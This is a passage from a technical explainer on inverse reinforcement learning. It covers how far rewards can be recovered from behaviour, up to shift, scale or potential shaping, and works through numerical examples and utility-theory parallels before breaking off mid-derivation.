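# Recovering relative rather than absolute rewards in inverse reinforcement learning

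## Rewards, values and what it means to recover them

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, so that a designer doesn't have to specify them by hand (Arora and Doshi, 2018). The agent may be a person driving a car, an animal looking for food or a computer program. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, for how good it is at that moment.

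Writing such a rule by hand is hard even for simple jobs. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that has to insert a peg using only camera images, and note that people can easily demonstrate tasks, such as walking or driving, that they would struggle to specify. Someone who wants to forecast an agent's actions in a changed environment may also need the specific rewards the agent faces, since rewards that merely fit its past behaviour may mislead, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They trace the problem of recovering rewards to control theory, where Kalman asked in 1964 whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function from optimal policies, and to the economics of the 1970s.

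A recovered reward function can have the wrong zero point and unit but still rank situations correctly and capture the relative sizes of the differences between their rewards. Whether that counts as success depends on how the rewards will be used, and on whether even this ranking and these relative differences can be inferred from behaviour.

### States, actions, rewards and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent is in a state $s$ at each step and picks an action $a$. The transition probabilities $T(s'|s,a)$ give the chance of each next state $s'$, which depends only on the current state and action. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans use the example of a car. The states are the car's possible locations and orientations, the actions are the control signals, and the transition probabilities describe how the car responds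 to them.

The agent also has a reward function $R$. In the simplest case the reward depends on the state alone and not on the action (a state-only reward); in general it can depend on the action too, and some authors let it depend on the next state as well. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward three steps away carries the weight $\gamma^3$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the agent's way of behaving, the probability with which it picks each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there onward:

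$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

An optimal policy makes this total as large as possible. It helps to have a symbol for the worth of a single action as well. $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

Reward and value are easy to confuse, and much of what follows depends on the difference. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto compare reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgement of how good it is to be in a state. They note that a state can always yield a low reward and still have a high value, because states that yield high rewards regularly follow it.

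For example, suppose a hiker can be in one of three states, Camp, Slope and Summit, which give rewards of 1, 0 and 2 per step. At each step the hiker can stay or move on, from Camp to Slope, from Slope to Summit, or from Summit back to Camp. The discount factor is 0.9. The best plan is to climb to the Summit and stay there. Under this plan, the value of the Summit is $2 + 0.9 \times 2 + 0.81 \times 2 + \dots = 2/(1-0.9) = 20$. The Slope gives no reward but leads to the Summit one step later, so its value is $0 + 0.9 \times 20 = 18$. The value of Camp is $1 + 0.9 \times 18 = 17.2$.

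| State | Reward | Q of staying | Q of moving on | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp | 1 | 16.48 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Slope | 0 | 16.2 | 18 | 18 |
| Summit | 2 | 20 | 17.48 | 20 |

Both Q columns assume that the hiker follows the best plan after the step in question. The Slope has the lowest reward of the three but a higher value than Camp. If an observer sees the hiker leave Camp for the Slope and concludes that the hiker enjoys slopes, the observer has mistaken value for reward.

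### The inverse problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward and looks for a good policy. Russell (1998) posed the reverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) developed methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, sees optimal behaviour, and has to infer a reward function from it. Ng and Russell wanted to use this to acquire skills from those who already have them and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

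In practice the observer sees a finite record of states and actions, not the policy itself. If the agent keeps visiting every state, the observer can estimate the policy by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. Cao and colleagues point out that these frequencies converge to the policy as the record grows. Estimating the policy is therefore a statistical problem, separate from the inverse problem of inferring the reward from a policy known exactly. Watching the agent for longer improves the estimate of the policy, but it cannot resolve any ambiguity that remains in the inverse problem.

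And there is ambiguity, starting with an embarrassing case. Suppose the reward is zero everywhere. Then every policy earns a total of zero, no policy beats any other, and so whatever the agent did was optimal. The formal condition for optimality gives the same answer. For a state-only reward, the reward of the current state is the same whichever action the agent picks, so it drops out of the comparison. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives what remains: the observed action $\pi(s)$ is optimal if, in every state and for every alternative $a$,

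$$\sum_{s'} T(s'|s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s')$$

A zero reward makes every value zero, so the condition becomes $0 \ge 0$. Any other constant reward also satisfies the condition. If all three of the hiker's states have a reward of 7, every plan has a value of 70.

Some uninformative rewards look less suspicious than constant ones. For example, a reward of 1 for whatever the agent was seen to do, and 0 for everything else, also makes the observed behaviour optimal, but it only restates that behaviour without explaining it. Cao and colleagues list a reward of this type among their pathological cases.

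Many different rewards can make the same observed behaviour optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. Their heuristic was to choose, among the rewards that fit, the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, whose margin is zero, but adds no evidence about which of the remaining rewards is true. Doubling every reward also doubles the margin, so the heuristic needs a cap on the size of the rewards, and the choice of cap sets their unit. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, still describe inverse reinforcement learning as inherently ill-posed, and use the name "feasible set" for all the rewards that can explain the same behaviour.

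### The noisy-choice model

A perfectly optimal agent's behaviour reveals little about the size of its rewards, because the agent takes the best action whether the advantage is small or large. The hiker above would still climb if the Summit's reward were 200 instead of 2. If the rewards for Camp and Slope are fixed at 1 and 0, an observer can infer from the climb only that the Summit's reward is at least 10/9 (about 1.11), the value at which climbing and staying at Camp for ever are equally good.

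Most work therefore assumes that the agent is somewhat noisy: it picks better actions more often, but not always. In the standard version the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its Q, divided by a noise level $\lambda$:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\lambda\big)}$$

For any two actions $a$ and $b$ it follows that

$$\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)} = \frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)}{\lambda}$$

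so the log-odds of the choice equal the gap in long-run worth, measured in units of $\lambda$. At Camp, moving on is better than staying by 0.72. With $\lambda = 1$ the hiker moves on about 67% of the time. On the Slope the gap is 1.8, and the figure rises to 86%. An observer who knows $\lambda$ can run this backwards and turn frequencies into gaps, which is far more than a perfect optimiser would give away. The gaps are gaps in Q, though, and Q mixes the immediate reward with everything that comes after it.

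The noise level $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent favors better actions. The hiker leaves Camp 52% of the time with $\lambda = 10$, which is close to chance, and 99.9% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the probability of the best action goes to one, so the optimal agent is the limiting case of the noisy one. The formula depends only on the ratio $Q/\lambda$, so $\lambda$ has the same unit as the reward.

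There are two versions of the model, and they differ in the future value that goes into Q. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set them side by side. In the "Boltzmann-rational" version, which the hiker's percentages use, Q is the ordinary one: the agent may slip now, but the calculation assumes it will act optimally afterwards. In the "maximum causal entropy" version the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising, equal to $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choice (a measure of how unpredictable the choice is). The formula for the action probabilities then follows from the optimisation, and the value of a state becomes

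$$V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_{a} \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

A state with two equally good actions is worth $\lambda \log 2$, or about $0.69\lambda$, more than a state with only one of them. Gleave and Toyer explain that the bonus for randomness lets the model treat an agent's suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Without it, a demonstration with a few errors would be impossible under every interesting reward.

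When the agent's choices are noisy, a zero reward also can no longer explain every behavior. If every reward is zero, all actions have the same Q-value and the agent must choose among them with equal probability, which a hiker who leaves Camp 67% of the time does not do.

### Degrees of agreement

Suppose a method has produced a reward function $\hat{R}$, and the true one is $R$. The mapping that would turn $\hat{R}$ into $R$ describes how closely they agree. The table lists degrees of agreement, roughly from strict to loose. Its last column gives a recovered reward that would qualify if the true rewards for Camp, Slope and Summit are 1, 0 and 2.

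| Agreement | Mapping to the true reward | Example of a recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Identical numbers | $R = \hat{R}$ | 1, 0, 2 |
| Same differences (shift only) | $R = \hat{R} + b$ | 11, 10, 12 |
| Differences in the same proportions (shift and scale) | $R = a\hat{R} + b$, with $a > 0$ | 30, 10, 50 |
| Same up to potential shaping | $R = \hat{R} + \gamma P(s') - P(s)$ | As the true reward, except: Camp to Slope −3.5; staying on Slope 0.5; Slope to Summit 5 |
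| Same order | $R = g(\hat{R})$, with $g$ any increasing function | 1, 0, 1.05 |

When only the shift $b$ is undetermined, researchers say that the data identify the reward "up to a constant". The data then determine all the differences in reward between states, in the true unit, but not the zero point.

If the scale $a$ is also unknown, the true and recovered rewards are related in the same way as Celsius and Fahrenheit. Fahrenheit converts to Celsius by $C = \tfrac{5}{9}F - \tfrac{160}{9}$, a positive affine mapping, which means that it multiplies by a positive factor and adds a constant. The two scales have different zeros and different sizes of degree, so converting changes the ratio between two temperatures. For example, 20 °C is twice 10 °C, but the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F. Converting still keeps the ratio between two differences. A rise from 20 to 40 °C is twice the rise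 from 10 to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 36 and 18 degrees. For the hiker, the step in reward from Slope to Camp is as large as the step from Camp to Summit, and the recovered rewards of 10, 30 and 50 preserve this. Here $a = 0.05$ and $b = -0.5$. Someone who knows the true rewards of two states, called anchors, can solve for both numbers as long as the two rewards differ, much as the freezing and boiling points of water calibrate a thermometer.

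Potential shaping takes any function $P$ of states and adds to each step's reward $\gamma$ times the $P$ of the state the agent enters, minus the $P$ of the state it leaves. In the table's example, $P$ is 5 on the Slope and 0 elsewhere. The recovered rewards for the two legs of the climb are −3.5 and 5, and shaping them with this $P$ gives the true rewards, 1 and 0. Discounted back to Camp, the recovered rewards add up to $-3.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 1$, as the true rewards do. Shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps in a way that cancels along the route. It leaves optimal policies unchanged but does not preserve the differences between individual rewards.

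Recovered rewards may match the true rewards only in order, much as someone without a thermometer can still rank objects from coldest to hottest. Recovered rewards of 1 for Camp, 0 for the Slope and 1.05 for the Summit correctly rank the Summit above Camp and Camp above the Slope. But an agent that maximised them would stay at Camp, because the climb is worthwhile only if the Summit's reward reaches 1.11.

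Each of the first three degrees in the table implies the next, since identical numbers have the same differences, and equal differences are in the same proportions, but this pattern does not hold for the whole table. A shift is also a special case of shaping when the process runs for ever, because a $P$ with the same value $k$ everywhere adds the constant $-(1-\gamma)k$ to every step. A change of scale is not a special case of shaping, so authors often allow a positive factor alongside the shaping. Neither shaping nor order implies the other. In the table, the shaped reward gets the order wrong because it is higher for the second leg than for the Summit itself, and the reward that gets the order right changes the best plan.

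Skalse and colleagues build their framework around this fact. They group together reward functions that cannot be distinguished using a given kind of data, and separately group those that give the same result in a given use, such as computing an optimal policy. The data suffice for the use if any two rewards in the same data group also give the same result in the use. These groupings give only a partial order over kinds of data and kinds of use. In some pairs, one is strictly more informative than the other, while in other pairs each separates some rewards that the other groups together.

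## The case that differences between states are enough

People often recover a reward in order to plan what the agent, or a machine acting on its behalf, should do. The zero and unit of the reward don't affect this planning. If the recovered reward is a positive affine transformation of the true one, both rank all policies in the same order, so the same policy is best under both.

### Why the shift and the scale cancel

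Let $G = \sum_t \gamma^t R_t$ be the discounted total of the rewards along one sequence of states. Replace every reward $R_t$ with $R'_t = aR_t + b$, where $a$ is positive. The new total is

$$G' = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (aR_t + b) = a\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t + b\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t = aG + \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

because $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The added term $b/(1-\gamma)$ depends on no state and no action, so it is the same for every sequence. Averaging over sequences doesn't change this. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\rho$ and any starting state $s$, the added term drops out of the comparison:

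$$V'^{\pi}(s) - V'^{\rho}(s) = a\,\big(V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\rho}(s)\big)$$

Since $a$ is positive, policies keep their ranking, including any ties. A negative $a$ would reverse the ranking, and an $a$ of zero would make all policies tie.

The hiker's recovered rewards of 30, 10 and 50 are 20 times the true rewards of 1, 0 and 2, plus 10. The scaling multiplies every value by 20, and with a discount factor of 0.9, the shift then adds $10/0.1 = 100$. The true values of 17.2, 18 and 20 therefore become 444, 460 and 500. Calculating the Summit's value directly also gives 500, because staying there gives 50 per step and $50/0.1 = 500$.

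The same argument works if the process stops after a fixed number of steps $T$. The added term is then $b(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, or $bT$ without discounting, which is again the same for every policy. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences from their journeys, that a constant shift is harmless only if the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise controlled.

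The result is standard. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) derives it from the linearity of expectations, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the two transformations separately, as "positive linear scaling" and "constant shift". Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove it for state-only rewards and draw the strongest conclusion from it. They call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Rewards that differ by a shift and a positive scale are equivalent in this sense. The shift is background reward that the agent receives whatever it does, and the scale is a choice of unit, like dollars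 or cents. On this view, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are the same reward function.

Amin and Singh therefore count a method as successful if it returns any reward function that is behaviourally equivalent to the true one. To compare reward functions, they subtract the lowest reward and divide by the range, so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. Both the hiker's true rewards and the recovered 30, 10 and 50 become 0.5, 0 and 1. If the agent's true reward is the same everywhere, they allow the method to return anything, because such an agent may behave exactly like one with real preferences.

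Behavioural equivalence is a demanding test because it covers environments the observer has never seen. A reward that only encodes the observed behaviour would fail it. An observer who knew the hiker's rewards up to shift and scale could compute the right plan even after a landslide closed the path from Slope to Summit.

### A world with three states

Suppose an agent moves among three states, A, B and C, with true rewards of 10, 12 and 16 per step. At each step it can stay where it is or move to either of the other two states. The discount factor is 0.5, and the agent follows the noisy-choice model with $\lambda = 2$.

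Wherever the agent is, it has the same three moves, so its future after the current step has the same worth, $F$, from every state. The value of a state is therefore its own reward plus this common amount, $V(s) = R(s) + F$, and the differences between values equal the differences between rewards:

$$V(B) - V(A) = 12 - 10 = 2, \qquad V(C) - V(A) = 16 - 10 = 6$$

This is a special feature of the example. For the hiker, Camp's reward is 1 higher than the Slope's, but its value is 0.8 lower.

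If we assume that the agent acts optimally after the current step, it then goes to C and stays there. C is then worth $16/(1-0.5) = 32$, so $F$ is $0.5 \times 32 = 16$ and the values are 26, 28 and 32. The maximum causal entropy version adds a bonus for randomising, which raises $F$ to about 17.86. All three values rise by the same amount, so both versions of the model predict the same choices.

A move to state $s'$ is worth the current reward plus $0.5\,V(s')$. The current reward is the same for all three moves, so moving to B is worth $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ more than moving to A, and moving to C is worth $0.5 \times 6 = 3$ more. Dividing by $\lambda = 2$ gives log-odds of 0.5 and 1.5 relative to A. For every move to A, the agent therefore makes on average $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ moves to B and $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$ to C. The probabilities of moving to A, B and C are $1/7.13$, $1.65/7.13$ and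 $4.48/7.13$.

| State | True reward | Value | Log-odds against A | Probability | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 26 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 28 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 1 |
| C | 16 | 32 | 1.5 | 0.63 | 3 |

The last column gives the rewards inferred by an observer who sees only the agent's moves. The observer knows the discount factor and the possible moves, and assumes that rewards depend on the state alone. The observer doesn't know the noise level and assumes $\lambda = 1$, half the true value. The logarithm of 0.23/0.14 is about 0.5. Multiplying by the assumed $\lambda$ gives a difference of 0.5 in the worth of the two moves, and dividing by the discount factor gives a difference of 1 in value, which here is also the difference in reward. The same steps give a difference of 3 between C and A. Setting A to zero, the observer gets rewards of 0, 1 and 3.

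The recovered rewards all differ from the true ones, but their spacing is right. C is three times as far above A as B is, just as in the true rewards, where the distances are 6 and 2. The example also satisfies the conditions under which Cao and colleagues prove that an observer who knows $\lambda$ can recover state-only rewards up to a constant. Many environments don't satisfy those conditions.

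### Finding the mapping from two anchors

Suppose the observer now learns the true rewards of two states, 10 for A and 16 for C. The mapping $R = ar + b$, where $r$ is the recovered reward, has to satisfy

$$10 = a \times 0 + b, \qquad 16 = a \times 3 + b$$

so $b = 10$ and $a = 2$, and the mapping is $R = 10 + 2r$. For B it gives $10 + 2 \times 1 = 12$, which is correct, although nobody told the observer anything about B's reward. With fifty states instead of three, the same two anchors would give the other forty-eight rewards.

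Two anchors cannot confirm that the mapping is right, since a straight line passes through any two points. If the observer had wrongly recovered 0, 2 and 3, the anchors would have given the same formula, $R = 10 + 2r$, and a wrong prediction of 14 for B, without revealing the error. Two anchors can expose an error only if no positive slope fits them. The slope is negative if the recovered rewards rank the two states in the wrong order, and zero if the recovered rewards differ but the true ones are equal. If the recovered rewards are equal but the true ones differ, no slope fits.

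Testing the mapping requires another known true reward, either B's or that of a fourth state, D. If the observer had recovered a reward of 5 for D, the mapping would predict a true reward of 20. Finding 20 would support the mapping, while finding 26 would show that no positive affine mapping fits all the known states, so something in the recovery had gone wrong.

A real record is finite, so a small mismatch proves little. After 1,000 observed moves, about 140 of them to A, the prediction of 12 for B has a standard error of about 0.35. Anchors are most useful near the two ends of the scale. If the observer knew the rewards of A and B instead and had to predict C, the standard error would be about 1.05, because any error in the short distance from A to B triples when the observer extends the line to C.

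An observer who knows $\lambda$ needs only one known reward to find the others. With $\lambda = 2$, the same frequencies give differences of 2 and 6 in the true unit, so knowing that A has a reward of 10 is enough to calculate the rest. Cao and colleagues observe that the agent's choices cannot reveal that first reward, so the observer has to see the agent's actual reward or value in at least one state.

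### Why choices cannot separate scale from noise

In the mapping $R = 10 + 2r$, the factor of 2 equals the true noise level divided by the assumed one. The observer can infer from the frequencies only the gap in worth between two moves divided by $\lambda$. Assuming half the true $\lambda$ therefore halves every recovered gap, and the mapping has to double them. Because the two anchors fix the scale, the observer can also use them to infer the agent's noise level, which is 2 times the assumed value of 1.

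The same holds in any environment. Suppose one agent has rewards $R$ and noise level $\lambda$, and another has rewards $aR + b$ and noise level $a\lambda$. Every $Q$ of the second agent is $a$ times that of the first, plus $b/(1-\gamma)$. For any two actions $x$ and $y$, the constant cancels in the difference and the factor $a$ cancels in the division:

$$\frac{Q'(s,x) - Q'(s,y)}{a\lambda} = \frac{a\,\big(Q(s,x) - Q(s,y)\big)}{a\lambda} = \frac{Q(s,x) - Q(s,y)}{\lambda}$$

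In the maximum causal entropy version, the bonus for randomising is proportional to $\lambda$, so it also grows by the factor $a$. The result still holds, and both agents make every choice with the same probabilities.

In the three-state world, the following agents all go to A, B and C with probabilities of 0.14, 0.23 and 0.63:

| Rewards of A, B, C | Noise level |
|---|---|
| 10, 12, 16 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 1 |
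| 0, 10, 30 | 10 |

The agent in the last row cares ten times as much about the differences as the one in the middle row and is ten times as noisy. Watching them for longer would only give more precise estimates of the same three probabilities, and they would also behave alike in a new environment. To tell them apart, the observer needs other information, such as a known difference in reward or a measurement of the noise level that does not rely on these choices.

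This is why results about noisy agents often leave only the shift open, without mentioning the scale. They take the noise level as given. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows $\lambda$, and Skalse and colleagues state their theorem on Boltzmann-rational agents for a given "inverse temperature", which is $1/\lambda$. Amin and Singh study perfect optimisers, which have no noise level, so their method also leaves the scale open. Tran and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in travel data, where a rescaled reward can fit the observed routes equally well if the analyst rescales the noise to match.

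Predicting a noisy agent's behaviour from recovered rewards requires the noise level that the observer assumed in recovering them. The rewards 0, 1 and 3 give the right predictions with $\lambda = 1$, the assumed level. Using the agent's true noise level of 2 instead would give a 48% chance that it goes to C, when the actual figure is 63%. Anyone who publishes recovered rewards should therefore report the assumed noise level too, although a planner who only wants the best policy can ignore it.

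### Why the order alone is too little

If neither the zero nor the unit matters, perhaps the spacing doesn't either, and a ranking of the states would do. A choice that involves chance shows why it won't. Consider two recovered reward functions for A, B and C:

- 0, 1, 3
- 0, 2, 3

Both functions rank C above B and B above A. Suppose the agent has a one-off choice between going to B for certain and an even chance of going to A or C. The gamble is worth $(0+3)/2 = 1.5$ under both functions, so the agent should gamble if B is worth 1 and take B if it is worth 2. With the true rewards, B gives 12 and the gamble gives 13 on average, so gambling is correct, and a planner using 0, 2 and 3 for A, B and C would choose wrongly.

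The two functions place B at different points between A and C. If $p$ is the chance of C at which the gamble is exactly as good as B, then

$$p = \frac{R(B) - R(A)}{R(C) - R(A)}$$

This fraction is $2/6 = 1/3$ for the true rewards, 1/3 for the rewards 0, 1 and 3, and 2/3 for 0, 2 and 3. A positive affine mapping never changes it, because the shift cancels in each difference and the scale cancels in the ratio.

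An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has the same structure. Someone going for a long walk has to decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry without an umbrella 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has $0.4 \times 10 = 4$, so taking it is better. If the three utilities are 4, 2 and 8 instead, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is now better, because taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 8 = 4.4$.

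Knowing only the order of the rewards may not be enough to determine the best plan, even without any gamble. The hiker would stay at Camp if the Summit's reward were only 1.05, although the order would be the same. Whether it is worth giving up something now for something better later depends on how much better it is.

In the three-state world, noise lets an observer infer the spacing between rewards. A perfect optimiser would always go to C under either reward function, and its behaviour wouldn't even show whether it prefers B to A. But an agent with rewards of 0, 2 and 3 and a noise level of 1 would go to A, B and C about 12%, 33% and 55% of the time, which an observer can distinguish from the 14%, 23% and 63% expected under the other reward function.

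### The same freedom in utility theory

Economists argued about what such numbers mean long before inverse reinforcement learning existed. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, describes how Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" held that choices reveal only an order of preference. Someone who takes tea over coffee and coffee over milk might have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or just as well 100, 0 and −8. In 1926 Frank Ramsey pointed out that choices under uncertainty reveal more, and in 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of the idea.

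Their method measures the spacing with lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility must then be 3/4 if Amsterdam's is 0 and Cardiff's is 1, or 4 if theirs are 1 and 5. Amsterdam and Cardiff are the anchors here, but their numbers are set by convention, whereas the observer in the three-state world looked up the true rewards.

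The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives the conditions under which this works for all outcomes. The agent must have a preference between any two lotteries or be indifferent between them (completeness), and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C (transitivity). No outcome may be so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs all other differences (continuity). Mixing the same third option into two lotteries, with the same probability, must not reverse the preference between them (independence). The textbook's version adds that only the final probabilities matter, not the number of stages in a lottery. An agent meets these conditions if and only if there is a utility function $U$ such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected $U$.

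The theorem also establishes that $U$ is unique up to a positive affine mapping. To see why, take a worst outcome $w$, a best outcome $z$ and any outcome $x$ that the agent finds exactly as good as a lottery with a chance $p$ of $z$ and otherwise $w$. Every utility function that represents the agent's preferences must then satisfy

$$\frac{U(x) - U(w)}{U(z) - U(w)} = p$$

The agent's preferences fix $p$, so two such functions can differ only in the values they assign to $w$ and $z$. Choosing those values amounts to choosing a zero and a unit.

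An agent that maximises its expected discounted reward is a special case in which the outcomes are whole sequences of states and the utility of a sequence is its total discounted reward $G$. The theorem permits changing $G$ to $aG + b/(1-\gamma)$. Someone who insists on the true zero and unit of an agent's reward is therefore asking for more than the standard theory of choice assigns to a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, without further assumptions, an option has utility only relative to other options.

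For state-only rewards, Amin and Singh prove a counterpart to this uniqueness result. Two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent only if they are identical after each is shifted and scaled so that its lowest reward is 0 and its highest is 1. If two reward functions place B at different points between A and C, some environment offers a choice between B and a lottery over A and C whose chance of C lies between those two points, and the optimal choice there differs between the two functions. Keeping the differences between states in proportion is therefore necessary and sufficient for optimal behaviour in every environment.

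Both uniqueness results assume that the observer knows the agent's choices among all possible lotteries or its behaviour in every possible environment. An observer usually sees only one environment with a few actions. Amin and Singh call the freedom to shift and scale the reward "representational unidentifiability" and recommend ignoring it. They use "experimental unidentifiability" for cases where the observed behaviour is also optimal under rewards with different spacing, and they regard those cases as a real failure to find the reward.

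## The objection that behaviour does not reveal the differences

The observer of the three-state world recovered the correct spacing between rewards because that agent's rewards depended only on the state, and the observer knew this. If rewards can also depend on the action, the agent's choices no longer determine the differences between states. An observer who knew the noise level and the discount factor could watch the agent indefinitely and still not know whether it likes being in B more than being in A. This problem is more serious than not knowing the zero or unit of the reward scale, because choosing a zero and a unit does not solve it.

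### Why shaping terms cancel

Potential shaping, which adds $\gamma P(s') - P(s)$ to the reward of each step, began as a way to help programs learn. A designer can add bonuses that encourage progress towards a distant goal, but badly chosen bonuses change which plan is best. Suppose the hiker gets a bonus of 5 for every step from Slope to Summit. Starting from the Summit, staying there is still worth 20, but walking the circuit through Camp and Slope for ever is now worth about 25.6, so the hiker would keep leaving the Summit to climb it again.

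Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that shaping bonuses do not change which policies are optimal, for any choice of $P$, which they call the potential. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the intuition that, without discounting, the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero, so an agent gains no extra reward by going around it.

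With discounting, the terms cancel one after another. Along a route $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the shaping adds

$$\big[\gamma P(s_1) - P(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma P(s_2) - P(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma P(s_3) - P(s_2)\big] + \dots$$

The first bracket contributes $\gamma P(s_1)$ and the second takes it away again. The second contributes $\gamma^2 P(s_2)$ and the third takes that away. After $t$ steps only $\gamma^t P(s_t) - P(s_0)$ remains, and its first part shrinks to nothing as $t$ grows. The total is $-P(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts. If $Q'$ and $V'$ are the worths under the shaped reward, then

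$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - P(s), \qquad V'(s) = V(s) - P(s)$$

All actions in a state lose the same amount of value, so the differences between them stay the same. A perfect optimiser therefore has the same best actions as before, and a noisy agent chooses each action with the same probability.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, shaping is the only change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, that is sure to be safe. Any other change can lead the agent to a plan that is worse under the original reward. Shaping terms, though useful to a designer, are a problem for an observer, who cannot detect them from behaviour because they do not change it.

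### Reversing the rewards of two states

Suppose an agent moves between two states, A and B. In each state it can stay or switch to the other. The discount factor is 0.5, and the true reward is 0 in A and 1 in B, whatever the agent does there. Shaping this reward with $P(A) = 0$ and $P(B) = 4$ changes the reward for staying in B, for example, from 1 to $1 + 0.5 \times 4 - 4 = -1$.

| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward | Q under true reward | Q under shaped reward |
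|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, switch | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B, stay | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| B, switch | 1 | −3 | 1.5 | −2.5 |

Under both rewards, the best plan is to go to B and stay there. From either state, choosing B is better than choosing A by 0.5. If the agent is noisy with $\lambda = 0.5$, the log-odds in favour of B are 1, so it chooses B 73% of the time from either state under both rewards.

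Yet under the shaped reward, both actions in B score below both actions in A. Someone who read these numbers as the agent's preferences would conclude that it dislikes being in B. They would say that it goes to B because it gets a reward of 2 for switching there, then stays because leaving gives −3 and staying gives −1. This explanation is odd, but it predicts every choice correctly.

No positive affine mapping turns the shaped reward back into the true one. The two actions in A have shaped rewards of 0 and 2 but the same true reward, so the mapping would need a factor of zero. Using only the best action in each state doesn't help, because the mapping would then have to turn 2 into 0 and −1 into 1, which requires a factor of −1/3.

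An observer could not reject the shaped version from the choices alone, but could if they also knew that the reward depended only on the state, because the shaped version gives different rewards for staying and switching.

### One free number for each state

The two-state example is typical. Cao and colleagues describe all the rewards that fit a given policy, for an agent that follows the maximum causal entropy version of the noisy-choice model. The observer knows the policy exactly, along with the transition probabilities, the discount factor and $\lambda$, and the agent takes every action with some positive probability. Choose any function $v$ of states. Then the reward

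$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

produces exactly the observed policy $\pi$, and the agent's values under this reward are $v$.

The formula comes from rearranging the choice model, in this version of which $\lambda \log \pi(a|s)$ equals $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. If we write $Q$ as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state and solve for the reward, we get the formula with $V$ in place of $v$. An observer who knew both the policy and the values could calculate the reward, but the policy alone does not constrain the values.

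To check that an arbitrary $v$ works, add the discounted future value to $f$. The result is $\lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s)$, which should be the agent's $Q$. Putting it into the formula for the value of a state gives

$$\lambda \log \sum_a \exp\left(\frac{\lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s)}{\lambda}\right) = v(s) + \lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a|s) = v(s)$$

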